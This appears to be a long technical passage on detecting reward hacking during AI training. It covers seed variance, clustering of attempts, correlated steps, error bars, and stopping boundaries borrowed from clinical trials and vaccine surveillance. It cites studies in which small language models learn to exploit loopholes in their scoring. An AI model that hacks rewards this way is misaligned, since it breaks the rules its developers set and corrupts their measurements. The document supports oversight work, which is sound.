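Researchers with enough computing power train the same model several times with different seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and plot the average. Each reward hacking curve in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* shows the mean of three runs, with shading from the lowest run to the highest. It is easy to read too much into this shading. At any given step, a fourth run from the same process would have a 50% chance of falling outside it, because that run is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last among the four.

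Averaging over runs can also make an abrupt change look gradual. Suppose the violation rate jumps from 1% to 50% in each of three runs, at steps 300, 500 and 700 respectively. The average rises from 1% to 17%, then 34%, then 50%, and with many more runs it would become a smooth ramp. A reader might conclude that the rate rises slowly enough to leave plenty of time to react, although it jumped abruptly in every run.

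Such differences in timing occur even between runs that differ only in their seeds. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports on 325 training runs in which small language models solved programming problems whose scoring had an exploitable loophole. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the loophole. For each of eight recipes, the researchers trained ten runs with different seeds and used five of them to estimate the median onset of the other five. The estimates were off by 24% on average.

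Tomilin and colleagues measured how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight simulated robot tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final reward and cost. The half-width of the interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Beyond five seeds the interval narrowed slowly, and on the hardest tasks the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with all 20.

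On two of the tasks, the interval from the first three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20 because those three runs happened to agree, which could not be seen from the interval itself. Such agreement is common with so few runs. If results follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three runs has a 22% chance of being less than half the true value. The standard formula allows for this by using a multiplier of 4.3 for three runs instead of 1.96. But that multiplier assumes a bell curve, and on the hardest tasks some runs failed to learn anything useful. If one run in five fails, the first three all succeed about half the time, and their interval then gives no sign that runs can fail.

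A developer training a large model usually has only one run to look at. Heineman and colleagues trained ten small models with different starting values and found that benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between models ($R^2 = 0.82$). A developer can therefore learn something from a single run about the spread between runs. However, this result concerns benchmark scores in ordinary pretraining. It is risky to extend it to a behavior that training reinforces once it appears, since the curve for such a behavior can be flat and fluctuate little before a sudden rise.

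*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise due to the choice of questions. If every run and every step uses the same questions, the second kind doesn't vary, so it isn't visible in a single curve or in the spread between seeds. A violation rate measured on one fixed set of tasks can therefore be smooth and repeatable across seeds but still unrepresentative of the tasks the developer cares about.

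### Repeated attempts at one task

The calculations for a single run have so far treated the 200 episodes at each step as independent. They are ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, and a task that tempts the model once will probably tempt it again. The standard measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, define it as

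$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between attempts at the same task. An ICC of 0 means that knowing the task does not help to predict the outcome, and an ICC of 1 means that all attempts at a task end the same way. With $n$ tasks and $m$ attempts at each, the variance of the overall average is

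$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm} = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}\big]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance, $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2$. The factor in square brackets measures how much clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of episodes by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent episodes that would carry as much information. With ten attempts per task and an ICC of 0.3, the factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 200 episodes are worth about 54.

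| ICC | Clustering factor, 10 attempts per task | Effective size of 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 |
| 0.77 | 7.9 | 25 |

Mustahsan and colleagues ran language-model agents 64 times on each question of two benchmarks and recorded whether each answer was correct. The ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions call for reasoning and tools, and from about 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. An ICC of 0.3 is at the low end for correct answers. The ICC for violations may be different because violations are much rarer.

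When violations are rare and occur on only a few tasks, the ICC roughly equals the violation rate on those tasks. Suppose violations occur on one task in 30, and the model breaks the rule in 30% of its attempts at those tasks. The overall rate is 1% and the ICC is 0.29. About half of all steps then contain none of these tasks and so no violations, while a step with two of them should produce about six.

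This raises the chance of a false alarm under the rule of six or more violations in a step from 1.6% per step to about 11%, so the developer should expect around 65 false alarms in the first 600 steps instead of nine or ten. At an ICC of 0.3, the standard deviation of the smoothed curve also nearly doubles, from 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points, which moves a limit set at three standard deviations from 1.15% to 1.29%. The expected curve then takes 34 steps to reach the limit after the shift instead of 17, and the burst that lifted the curve to 1.19% no longer takes it over the limit.

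Clustering also weakens the evidence from a clean record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that 299 approximately independent prompts without a harmful answer are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with less than a 5% chance of error. Under the pattern of one tempting task in 30, the developer would need 91 clean tasks with ten attempts each, or 910 episodes.

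More attempts at the same tasks cannot make up the loss. As $m$ grows, the effective number of attempts per task, $m/(1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC})$, approaches a ceiling of $1/\text{ICC}$. At an ICC of 0.3, ten attempts are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3, which is close to the ceiling. The same ceiling limits what a developer can learn by running a detector repeatedly on the same transcript. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item of a benchmark ten times, and the ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

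Spreading the same number of episodes over more tasks helps. Two hundred tasks with one attempt each would have a clustering factor of 1, whatever the ICC. In Arena, people compare two language models' answers to prompts that rarely repeat. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation between judgments on the same prompt left the variance there almost unchanged (the median ratio was 1.000). Training methods such as GRPO need several attempts per task, so a developer can't drop the repeats from training. But if screening is expensive and the batch is large, the developer can screen one attempt at each of many tasks rather than ten attempts at a few.

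### Correlation between steps and within episodes

Successive policies share nearly all their parameter values, so a behavior present at step 400 is usually still there at step 401. Chance events at one step can also affect the next. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores, for each task, the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. At each step it draws attempts from these probabilities, and the outcomes then shift the probabilities for all tasks, including those not in the batch. A chance hack can therefore raise the hacking rate on other tasks in later steps. In their real training runs, increasing the number of attempts per task, within a range of 16 to 64, could make hacking start earlier, which the researchers attribute to a better chance of discovering and reinforcing a rare hack.

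When measurements $x_1, \dots, x_n$ fluctuate around a fixed average and the correlation between values $k$ steps apart is $\rho_k$, the variance of their mean is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

The simplest model of such a series is the first-order autoregressive process, in which each value keeps a fraction $r$ of the previous deviation from the average and adds fresh noise. The correlation at distance $k$ is then $r^k$, and for a long series the bracket simplifies to $(1+r)/(1-r)$. The effective sample size is

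$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, 600 steps are worth 200 independent ones, and with $r = 0.9$ they are worth 32. The rule also applies to the smoothed curve. If the raw values are independent, the smoothed ones follow this process with $r = b = 0.99$, so 600 smoothed points are worth about three independent readings. Each reading is as precise as an average of 199 raw steps, so smoothing has not changed the amount of information about the average. Treating the 600 points as independent measurements, for instance by fitting a trend line with ordinary error bars, greatly overstates the evidence.

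The rule can fail badly for violation counts. Suppose the true rate drifts slowly around 1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points and a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next. Sampling noise at each step lowers the correlation between neighbouring counts to about 0.15. With that value, the rule implies that 600 steps are equivalent to about 450 independent ones. The full formula gives about 90, because the weak correlation persists for dozens of steps and its contributions add up. A developer should therefore check correlations between steps that are far apart as well as between neighbours.

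Measurements within an episode are also correlated. Greenberg and Mannor found that the rewards of a simulated running robot stayed correlated over hundreds of the 1,000 moments in an episode. The strength of the correlation depended on the position in the episode as well as the distance between moments, so a single value of $r$ cannot describe it. Costs and violations have the same problem. A robot that is over the speed limit now will probably still be over it a moment later, and an agent that finds a password may use it in 30 consecutive actions. Counting by episode avoids this problem because those 30 actions count as one violation. The 200 episodes in a step provide at most 200 observations, however many thousands of moments they contain.

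### Getting error bars from the data

A developer does not need to know the ICC in advance, because the data reveal how strongly violations clump. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a clustered standard error, which social scientists developed for surveys:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j \ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})$$

Here $n$ is the number of episodes, $s_{i,c}$ is the score of attempt $i$ at task $c$ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), and SE is the ordinary standard error. The added term grows when attempts at the same task deviate from the average in the same direction. For a step with six violations among 200 episodes (3%), the ordinary standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The clustered standard error is 2.9 points if all six violations belong to one task and 1.0 if they belong to six different tasks.

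The formula needs many clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested it on simulated data and found that its intervals missed the true value too often in small samples. A Bayesian model that gives each task its own success rate was the only method tested that had the right coverage at every sample size. The problem is worse when violations are rare. In the example with one tempting task in 30, about half of the steps contain no violations. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the rate is certain to be zero.

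Batch means extend the same idea to correlation over time. The developer cuts a stretch of the run into blocks of consecutive steps, calculates the violation rate in each, and estimates the standard error from the scatter of the block rates. If the blocks are much longer than the correlation lasts, their rates are almost independent, and the developer doesn't need a formula for the correlation. In the example of the slowly wandering rate, treating the 600 steps as independent gives a standard error about 60% too small. With 30 blocks of 20 steps, it is still about a third too small on average. With six blocks of 100 steps, it is only about a tenth too small on average, but the estimate is erratic because it rests on just six block rates.

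The block bootstrap is a more flexible version. An ordinary bootstrap builds many artificial datasets by drawing single observations at random from the data, with repetition, and measures how much a statistic varies among them. Drawing single steps would break up the correlation between them, so the block bootstrap draws blocks of consecutive steps and strings them together. It also keeps all ten attempts at a task together. The developer can then estimate the spread of almost any statistic, including the highest point of a smoothed curve, whose spread has no simple formula. Correlation still breaks at every join between blocks, which is again a reason to use fewer, longer blocks.

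Greenberg and Mannor use the same principle when they draw whole episodes to set the threshold of their test for falling rewards. Their agent has finished training, so every episode is an equally good sample of its normal behavior. During training, drawing blocks at random makes sense only if the violation rate has no lasting trend.

### Correlation is different from drift

All of these corrections assume that the measurements fluctuate around a fixed average. A correlated series may drift from that average for a while, but it eventually returns, so a long enough series gives a good estimate of the average. Training, however, is meant to change the policy permanently. Once a run reaches the onset of hacking as Deng and colleagues define it, the low rate in the early steps no longer indicates how the current policy behaves.

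The running example shows how a correct error bar can mislead. The violation rate over the whole run is 1.4%. With 200,000 episodes and an ICC of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 54,000, and the 95% confidence interval is 1.3% to 1.5%. No policy in the run had a rate in that range. The interval correctly describes the average over the run, and more data would narrow it without making it describe any single policy.

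Drift can also look like correlation. If the episodes in the example are independent apart from the jump in the rate, the correlation between neighbouring steps, measured over the whole run, is still about 0.26. The autoregressive rule would convert that to an effective sample size of 590 steps, giving an estimate of 1.4% with slightly wider error bars. One warning sign is that the correlation hardly fades with distance. It is still 0.22 between steps 50 apart, where an autoregressive process with $r = 0.26$ would have practically none. Batch means give a much wider interval because the rates in the four late blocks of 100 steps differ clearly from those in the six early ones. Looking at the blocks in order is better than accepting the wider interval, because it reveals the jump.

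When a rate moves slowly, it is harder to tell whether a rise over the last 200 steps is one of the long waves that a correlated series produces or the start of a permanent change. A single run that is only a few waves long doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. The developer needs other evidence, such as the curves of earlier runs, the transcripts behind the rise or knowledge of what changed in the tasks.

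To measure how often one particular policy breaks the rule, the developer can save a checkpoint and run extra episodes with its parameters frozen, which avoids drift. With one attempt at each of 5,000 tasks, a measured rate of 1% would have a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, and neither clustering nor correlation between steps would affect this error. The extra episodes take computing time that could have gone to training, and if the run continues in the meantime, the result describes a policy that later updates have already replaced.

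## Stopping boundaries from clinical trials

A developer who wants to act on violation counts while training continues must check them repeatedly, and each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Clinical trials have the same problem. A trial recruits patients over months or years, and the evidence may be conclusive long before the planned end. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a course chapter, describes how patients may go on receiving a treatment that the accumulated data could already have shown to be inferior. Statisticians responded with stopping boundaries, which set a threshold for each check so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at a chosen value.

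### How repeated looks add up

Most boundaries apply to a cumulative z-score. If a detector has screened $n$ episodes and found $D$ violations, and the limit is $p_0$, then

$$Z = \frac{D - n p_0}{\sqrt{n p_0 (1-p_0)}}$$

The numerator is the number of violations minus the number the limit allows. The denominator is the standard deviation of that difference when the true rate equals the limit and the episodes are independent. A single test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when $Z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

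Suppose the developer applies this test after each of several equal blocks of data. If the looks were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, over five looks and 40% over ten. The true probabilities are lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. The z-scores at looks $j$ and $k$, where $j < k$, have a correlation of $\sqrt{j/k}$, so the scores at looks nine and ten have a correlation of 0.95 and usually agree.

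In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the chance of at least one false alarm under repeated testing for binomial, normal and exponential data. For normal data, the chance is about 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches certainty if testing never ends. The usual error formulas hold only for a single analysis, according to *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, a first-person history of the field.

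### Two ways to set the boundary

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold at every look. Dividing 5% equally among ten looks gives a level of 0.5% per look, or a threshold of 2.81. This is stricter than necessary because it ignores the correlation between looks. In 1974 Klim McPherson calculated that a level of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the total at 5%, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. McPherson also wanted trial protocols to fix the number and timing of looks in advance.

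Stuart Pocock's boundary, from 1977, uses this constant threshold. For $K$ equally spaced looks, the statistician finds the number $c$ that satisfies

$$P\big(|Z_k| \ge c \ \text{ for some } k \le K\big) = \alpha$$

when the null hypothesis is true. With $\alpha$ at 5%, $c$ is 2.41 for five looks and 2.56 for ten.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different boundary in 1979. They held the threshold for the accumulated excess constant, instead of the threshold for the z-score. Early in a trial the excess has a small standard deviation, so the same excess corresponds to a much larger z-score. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* writes the boundary as a constant divided by the square root of the information collected so far. For equally spaced looks, this becomes

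$$|Z_k| \ge c\,\sqrt{K/k}$$

With ten looks, $c$ is 2.09, so the threshold falls from 6.60 at the first look to 2.09 at the last, slightly above the 1.96 for a single test.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries with a simpler one named after Richard Peto, using five looks at the data. Pocock's boundary requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look. Peto's requires a p-value below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last. The O'Brien-Fleming threshold at the last look is about 0.04.

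A trial with a stricter final threshold needs more patients if it runs to its end. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalysed a trial of treatments for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and found that it would have needed 702 patients with an O'Brien-Fleming rule and 838 with a Pocock rule, which has the stricter final threshold. At the second interim analysis, the trial would have stopped for lack of benefit under the Pocock design but continued under the O'Brien-Fleming design.

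### Ten looks at the running example

Suppose the developer in the running example checks the violation count every 100 steps. The true violation rate is 1%, equal to the limit, until step 600, and 2% afterwards. By step 700 the detector has screened 140,000 episodes and is expected to have found 1,600 violations, 200 more than the limit allows. The standard deviation of the count is 37, so the expected z-score is about 5.4. If attempts at the same task are similar enough to give a clustering factor of 3.7, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7}$ and the expected z-score falls to about 2.8.

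| Step | Expected z, independent episodes | Expected z, clustering factor 3.7 | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 | 3.81 |
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 2.56 | 2.69 |
| 700 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| 800 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 2.56 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 18.0 | 9.3 | 2.56 | 2.09 |

The expected z-score crosses both boundaries at step 700, the first look after the change at step 600. With independent episodes, an alarm at that look is almost certain. With clustering, the probability is only about 60%, because the expected score is 2.8 and chance can easily push the observed score below the 2.5 needed for an alarm. If no alarm comes at step 700, one almost certainly comes at step 800.

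These thresholds are two-sided, so they split the 5% equally between surprisingly high and surprisingly low counts. A developer who raises an alarm only for high counts therefore has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

The O'Brien-Fleming rule is especially easy to apply as a count. The developer raises an alarm at any look where total violations exceed the limit by 93, or by 179 with clustering. After the change, the excess grows by two violations per step, so it reaches the alarm level after about 46 steps on average, or about 89 with clustering, though the developer learns of this only at the next look.

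Looking at every step removes that wait and raises the threshold only slightly, from 93 to about 100 violations, or from 179 to about 190 with clustering. The average delay falls from 100 steps to about 50 with independent episodes, and from about 140 to 95 with clustering. With frequent looks, most of the remaining delay is the time needed to collect enough evidence.

### Spending the false alarm probability

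The original designs of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming assume that the data are examined at equal intervals. In practice, committees postpone meetings and data arrive late. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed alpha spending, which fixes in advance the rate at which the false alarm probability is used up but leaves the dates of the looks open.

The method measures progress by the information fraction $t$, the information collected so far divided by the total planned. In the running example, $t$ is the number of episodes screened divided by 200,000. A spending function $\alpha^*(t)$ then sets how much of the total false alarm probability $\alpha$ the developer may have used by that point. The two best-known functions imitate the older boundaries:

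$$\text{O'Brien-Fleming type:}\quad \alpha^*(t) = 2 - 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

$$\text{Pocock type:}\quad \alpha^*(t) = \alpha \,\ln\big(1 + (e-1)\,t\big)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. Both functions start at zero and reach $\alpha$ when $t = 1$. For a one-sided $\alpha$ of 2.5%, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 2.24.

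| Step | Information fraction | Spent, O'Brien-Fleming type | Spent, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | practically 0 | 0.40% |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.004% | 1.04% |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.15% | 1.55% |
| 700 | 0.7 | 0.74% | 1.97% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The developer turns the spending function into thresholds one look at a time. The first threshold $b_1$ satisfies $P(Z_1 \ge b_1) = \alpha^*(t_1)$. Each later one satisfies

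$$P\big(Z_1 < b_1, \dots, Z_{k-1} < b_{k-1},\ Z_k \ge b_k\big) = \alpha^*(t_k) - \alpha^*(t_{k-1})$$

The right-hand side is the share of $\alpha$ available for look $k$. The shares add up to $\alpha$, as *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* explains. If the developer takes the step 300 look at step 350 instead, the new threshold is calculated from $\alpha^*(0.35) - \alpha^*(0.2)$, and nothing else needs to change.

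*Adaptive designs in critical care trials* notes that a spending function does not strictly require fixing the number or timing of looks beforehand. However, the timing must not depend on the results. A developer who starts looking every day because the last count was worrying can push the false alarm probability above 2.5%. Looking more often in response to a worrying count is natural during a training run, and an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid at any stopping time, allows it.

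A second condition is that data used in an earlier test do not change afterwards. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the "anchoring assumption". Health records often violate it because hospitals add and correct entries. Training data can violate it too. If a developer improves the detector halfway through the run and rescreens old transcripts, the counts used in earlier tests change, and the thresholds no longer have the intended error rate. The developer could keep the old labels for the existing test and start a separate test, with its own share of $\alpha$, for the new detector.

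### Wald's sequential test

The oldest method of this family needs no schedule of looks. Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945, and factories had used it during the war to check production. It compares two specific rates, $p_0$ and a higher rate $p_1$, by the logarithm of how much better the second explains the data:

$$r = D \log\theta + n \log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}, \qquad \theta = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

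With $p_0 = 1\%$ and $p_1 = 2\%$, every violation adds 0.69 to the score and every clean episode subtracts 0.010. The tester rejects $p_0$ if the score rises above roughly $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and accepts $p_0$ if it falls below roughly $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, where $\beta$ is the tolerated probability of missing a rate of $p_1$. With $\alpha = 2.5\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the thresholds are 3.58 and −2.28. If the rate were 2% from the first step and the episodes were independent, the score would gain an average of 0.78 per step and cross the upper threshold after about five steps.

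Wald's test has no maximum length, and it tends to run longest when the true rate lies between $p_0$ and $p_1$. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this is why the test never became common in randomised trials. Stopping early to accept $p_0$ is also undesirable in safety monitoring. Anne Goldman therefore proposed a truncated version in 1987 that can stop early only to reject $p_0$ and otherwise ends at a fixed sample size.

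Neither version detects the doubling of the violation rate in the running example. Wald's original would accept the 1% rate and stop after about four steps. In the truncated version, the score loses 0.62 per step while the rate is 1%, so it is about −374 when the rate doubles. It then gains 0.78 per step, but only 400 steps remain, and it ends the run at about −61 without approaching an alarm. The score rises on average only when the violation rate is above 1.44%, and the average rate over the whole run is 1.4%. Cumulative-sum methods for detecting change avoid building up a negative score by not letting it fall below zero.

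The choice of $p_1$ is a weakness in its own right, since nobody knows in advance how bad a problem will be. The maximized sequential probability ratio test replaces $p_1$ with whatever rate fits the data best, and sets the score to zero if that rate is not above $p_0$. For counts of rare events, with $\mu$ expected under the null hypothesis, the score when $D > \mu$ is

$$\text{LLR} = D \log\frac{D}{\mu} - (D - \mu)$$

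The analyst compares the score with a constant critical value computed before monitoring starts. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that this value depends on $\alpha$, the type of model, the number of looks and the sample size expected at each look. At step 700 of the running example, 1,600 violations against 1,400 expected give a score of 13.7, or 3.7 after division by the clustering factor. For large counts, the score is about half the square of the z-score, so a constant critical value acts much like Pocock's boundary. Pocock's z-score boundary of 2.56 corresponds to a score of about 3.3, so the maximized test would probably raise an alarm at the same look.

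### What vaccine surveillance learned

The maximized test came from vaccine monitoring. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers, looks for adverse events in medical records. It adopted frequent sequential testing, known as rapid cycle analysis, in 2005, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*. Vaccine monitoring resembles a training run more than a clinical trial does, because its data come from routine activity and nobody assigns treatments at random.

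The test has performed well on past data. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a trial on six years of records from about eight million insured people. The researchers looked for known risks of five drugs and used two other drugs, for which they expected no signal, as negative controls. The test found the known risk for four of the five drugs and gave no false signal for either control, but two controls are too few to measure a false alarm rate.

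Stopping boundaries limit alarms due to chance, but they do not protect against errors caused by changes in how people record events. In an early pilot, developers of the surveillance system checked their method on an old whole-cell pertussis vaccine, which earlier studies had linked to more seizures than its acellular replacement. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the old vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had risen strongly over time, most likely because the insurers had become better at collecting data, and the comparison did not separate this trend from the effect of the vaccine. A better detector or a new batch of environments could cause the same problem in a training run.

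Surveillance staff therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* tested monthly against background rates of disease and ran sensitivity analyses whenever a signal crossed the threshold. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following a signal with a large, carefully designed cohort study. A developer could similarly freeze a checkpoint, run it on many tasks and read the flagged transcripts.

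### Are strict early boundaries right for safety?

O'Brien and Fleming designed their boundary for trials of whether a treatment works. A strict early threshold makes sense in these trials because stopping after a few dozen patients, when the drug looks good, leaves doctors with a poor estimate of its benefit and little information about its side effects. In a trial of whether a treatment harms people, the same threshold can delay stopping, so more patients receive a harmful treatment.

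*TITE-Safety* (Martens, Lian and Logan, 2025) compares rules for stopping a trial when too many patients have toxic reactions. It simulates trials of 50 and 200 patients in which the tolerable rate of toxic reactions is 10% or 25%, with 10,000 datasets per scenario. All the rules kept the false alarm rate at 5% or less. When the treatment was too toxic, the O'Brien-Fleming rule was the most likely to detect it and Pocock's the least likely, but trials using these two rules had the most toxic reactions on average. Trials using a truncated version of Wald's test with a high $p_1$ had the fewest.

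The O'Brien-Fleming rule fails because it tends to detect the problem late. Pocock's rule failed because it used at least half of its 5% on the first tenth of the patients, when there was little evidence to act on, and was then too lenient for the rest of the trial. A Bayesian rule fell in between. It starts from a prior belief equivalent to having already observed some patients at the tolerable rate, and it stops the trial when the probability that the true rate is higher than this is large enough. A strong prior, equivalent to a quarter of the planned patients, worked better than a weak one.

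Martens and colleagues also redesigned the safety rules of a real trial of bone marrow transplants for 30 children with severe sickle cell disease. One rule concerned a severe immune reaction expected in up to 15% of patients. If the true rate were 35%, the rules would perform as follows.

| Rule | Probability of an alarm | Expected reactions | Expected patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming | 81.7% | 6.9 | 20.6 |
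| Bayesian, strong prior | 79.3% | 6.4 | 18.9 |
| Truncated Wald test | 74.7% | 6.0 | 17.8 |

The Bayesian rule has slightly less power but prevents about 0.6 reactions per trial. The Wald test prevents another 0.3 but misses an unsafe treatment one time in four. Martens and colleagues favour the Bayesian rule here. In the actual trial, none of the three rules would have raised an alarm.

*TITE-Safety*'s main innovation is to include patients whose follow-up is incomplete. If doctors watch each patient for 100 days, a patient who has had no reaction after 30 days counts as 0.3 of an observation. When the tolerable rate was 10% and the true rate at least 25%, this reduced toxic reactions by 5–8% with a 30-day window and by 15–22% with a 100-day window, compared with waiting for complete follow-up. The abstract reports a reduction of 20% or more, which fits only the top of this range. A developer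 could use the same idea for agent episodes that run for days or for flags awaiting human review, but it would add little for short episodes with an automatic detector.

Data arrive faster in a training run than in these trials. Enrolling the 30 transplant patients took four years, whereas the running example produces 20,000 screened episodes before the first look. The next table gives the look at which the expected z-score first crosses each boundary if the rate is too high from the first step, again with a clustering factor of 3.7.

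| True rate from step 1 | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | step 100 | step 100 |
| 1.5% | step 100 | step 200 |
| 1.3% | step 200 | step 300 |
| 1.1% | not within the run | step 900 |

With this much data, a boundary that is strict at early looks delays the alarm by at most one look for the large excesses, and it is the only one of the two boundaries likely to catch the small excess. Early strictness would matter far more if a person reviewed 20 episodes per step than it does when a program screens 200. If the limit is zero, the developer needs no boundary, since any confirmed violation exceeds the limit.

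A policy usually needs time to discover that cheating increases its reward, so dangerous changes may come late in the run. A developer who expects this should save most of the false alarm probability $\alpha$ for later. A developer who expects trouble from newly added environments could spend more of $\alpha$ just after each addition, provided they plan this before seeing the results.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

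The statistics of a clinical trial assume that patients are independent, which is nearly true because one patient's reaction rarely causes another's. A training run meets this assumption only in part, because episodes come in groups of attempts at the same task and later policies learn from earlier episodes. The clustering factor corrects the z-score for the grouping. If the true factor is 3.7 and the developer ignores it, the O'Brien-Fleming rule with ten looks raises a false alarm in about 20% of runs instead of 2.5%. Correlation between steps needs a similar correction. The boundary calculation also assumes that the data added between looks are independent of the earlier data, so this correlation distorts the boundaries less when looks are 100 steps apart than when the developer looks at every step.

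The most serious mismatch is that a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while a policy changes during training. Pooling patients therefore gives a better estimate of one quantity, but a cumulative z-score from a training run pools different policies and tests whether the average rate so far is above the limit. This problem does not appear in the running example because the rate there is exactly at the limit until the change. If the rate were instead 0.2% for the first 600 steps and 2% for the remaining 400, the run would produce 1,840 violations on average, against the 2,000 that the limit allows. None of the boundaries would be likely to raise an alarm, although the last 400 policies would all break the rule at twice the permitted rate.

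The developer can avoid this by testing only the block of data collected since the previous look. Successive looks are then independent if correlation between steps has faded by the next look, and a one-sided threshold of 2.80 at each of ten looks gives a total false alarm probability of 2.5%. In both versions of the example, the block from step 601 to step 700 has an expected z-score of 14.2, or 7.4 with clustering, so an alarm is practically certain. However, the block test is less likely to detect a small, lasting excess. If the rate is 1.1% throughout and the clustering factor is 3.7, it raises an alarm in about 20% of runs, compared with about 60% for the O'Brien-Fleming rule on cumulative data.

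Many trials have a control group, seen at the same hospitals in the same months. If a new blood test doubles the number of reactions that doctors notice, it does so in both groups. Safety rules such as those in *TITE-Safety* have no control group and compare a single group with a fixed rate, as a developer would. But a developer could create a control by running a frozen checkpoint from early in training on the same tasks and screening it with the same detector. If both rates rise, the tasks or the detector has changed; if only the current policy's rate rises, training is the likelier cause. With equal numbers of control and training episodes, the difference between the rates has about twice the variance of a single rate, so the comparison needs about twice as many episodes from each policy for the same precision. The control episodes also take extra computing time.

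The information fraction depends on a trial's planned size, but developers often extend or shorten training runs. If the developer has used the full 2.5% false alarm probability by step 1,000 and training continues to step 1,500, none is left for the last 500 steps. Planning for 1,500 steps from the start avoids this but raises the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at step 700 from 2.5 to about 3.1. With clustering, the alarm in the running example would then probably be delayed until step 800.

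Finally, trials stop early to protect the people in them. A late alarm is more tolerable in training, because an episode in a sealed simulation injures nobody and a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, whereas doctors cannot reverse a toxic reaction in a patient. But rewarded violations still do harm by shaping later policies, and if the agent has working credentials or access to live systems, violations can harm outsiders directly, much as a trial can harm its patients.

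### Who decides when a boundary is crossed

In large trials, a data monitoring committee reads the interim results. The CTSA Collaborative DSMB Workgroup's *DSMB Training Manual* (2018) traces these committees to the 1960s, when a report to the US National Heart Institute recommended that experts not directly involved in a trial review its conduct and that trials have a way to close early. US regulations explicitly require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, but the National Institutes of Health has required one for large multicentre trials since 1998. The manual recommends matching the intensity of monitoring to a study's risk, size and complexity.

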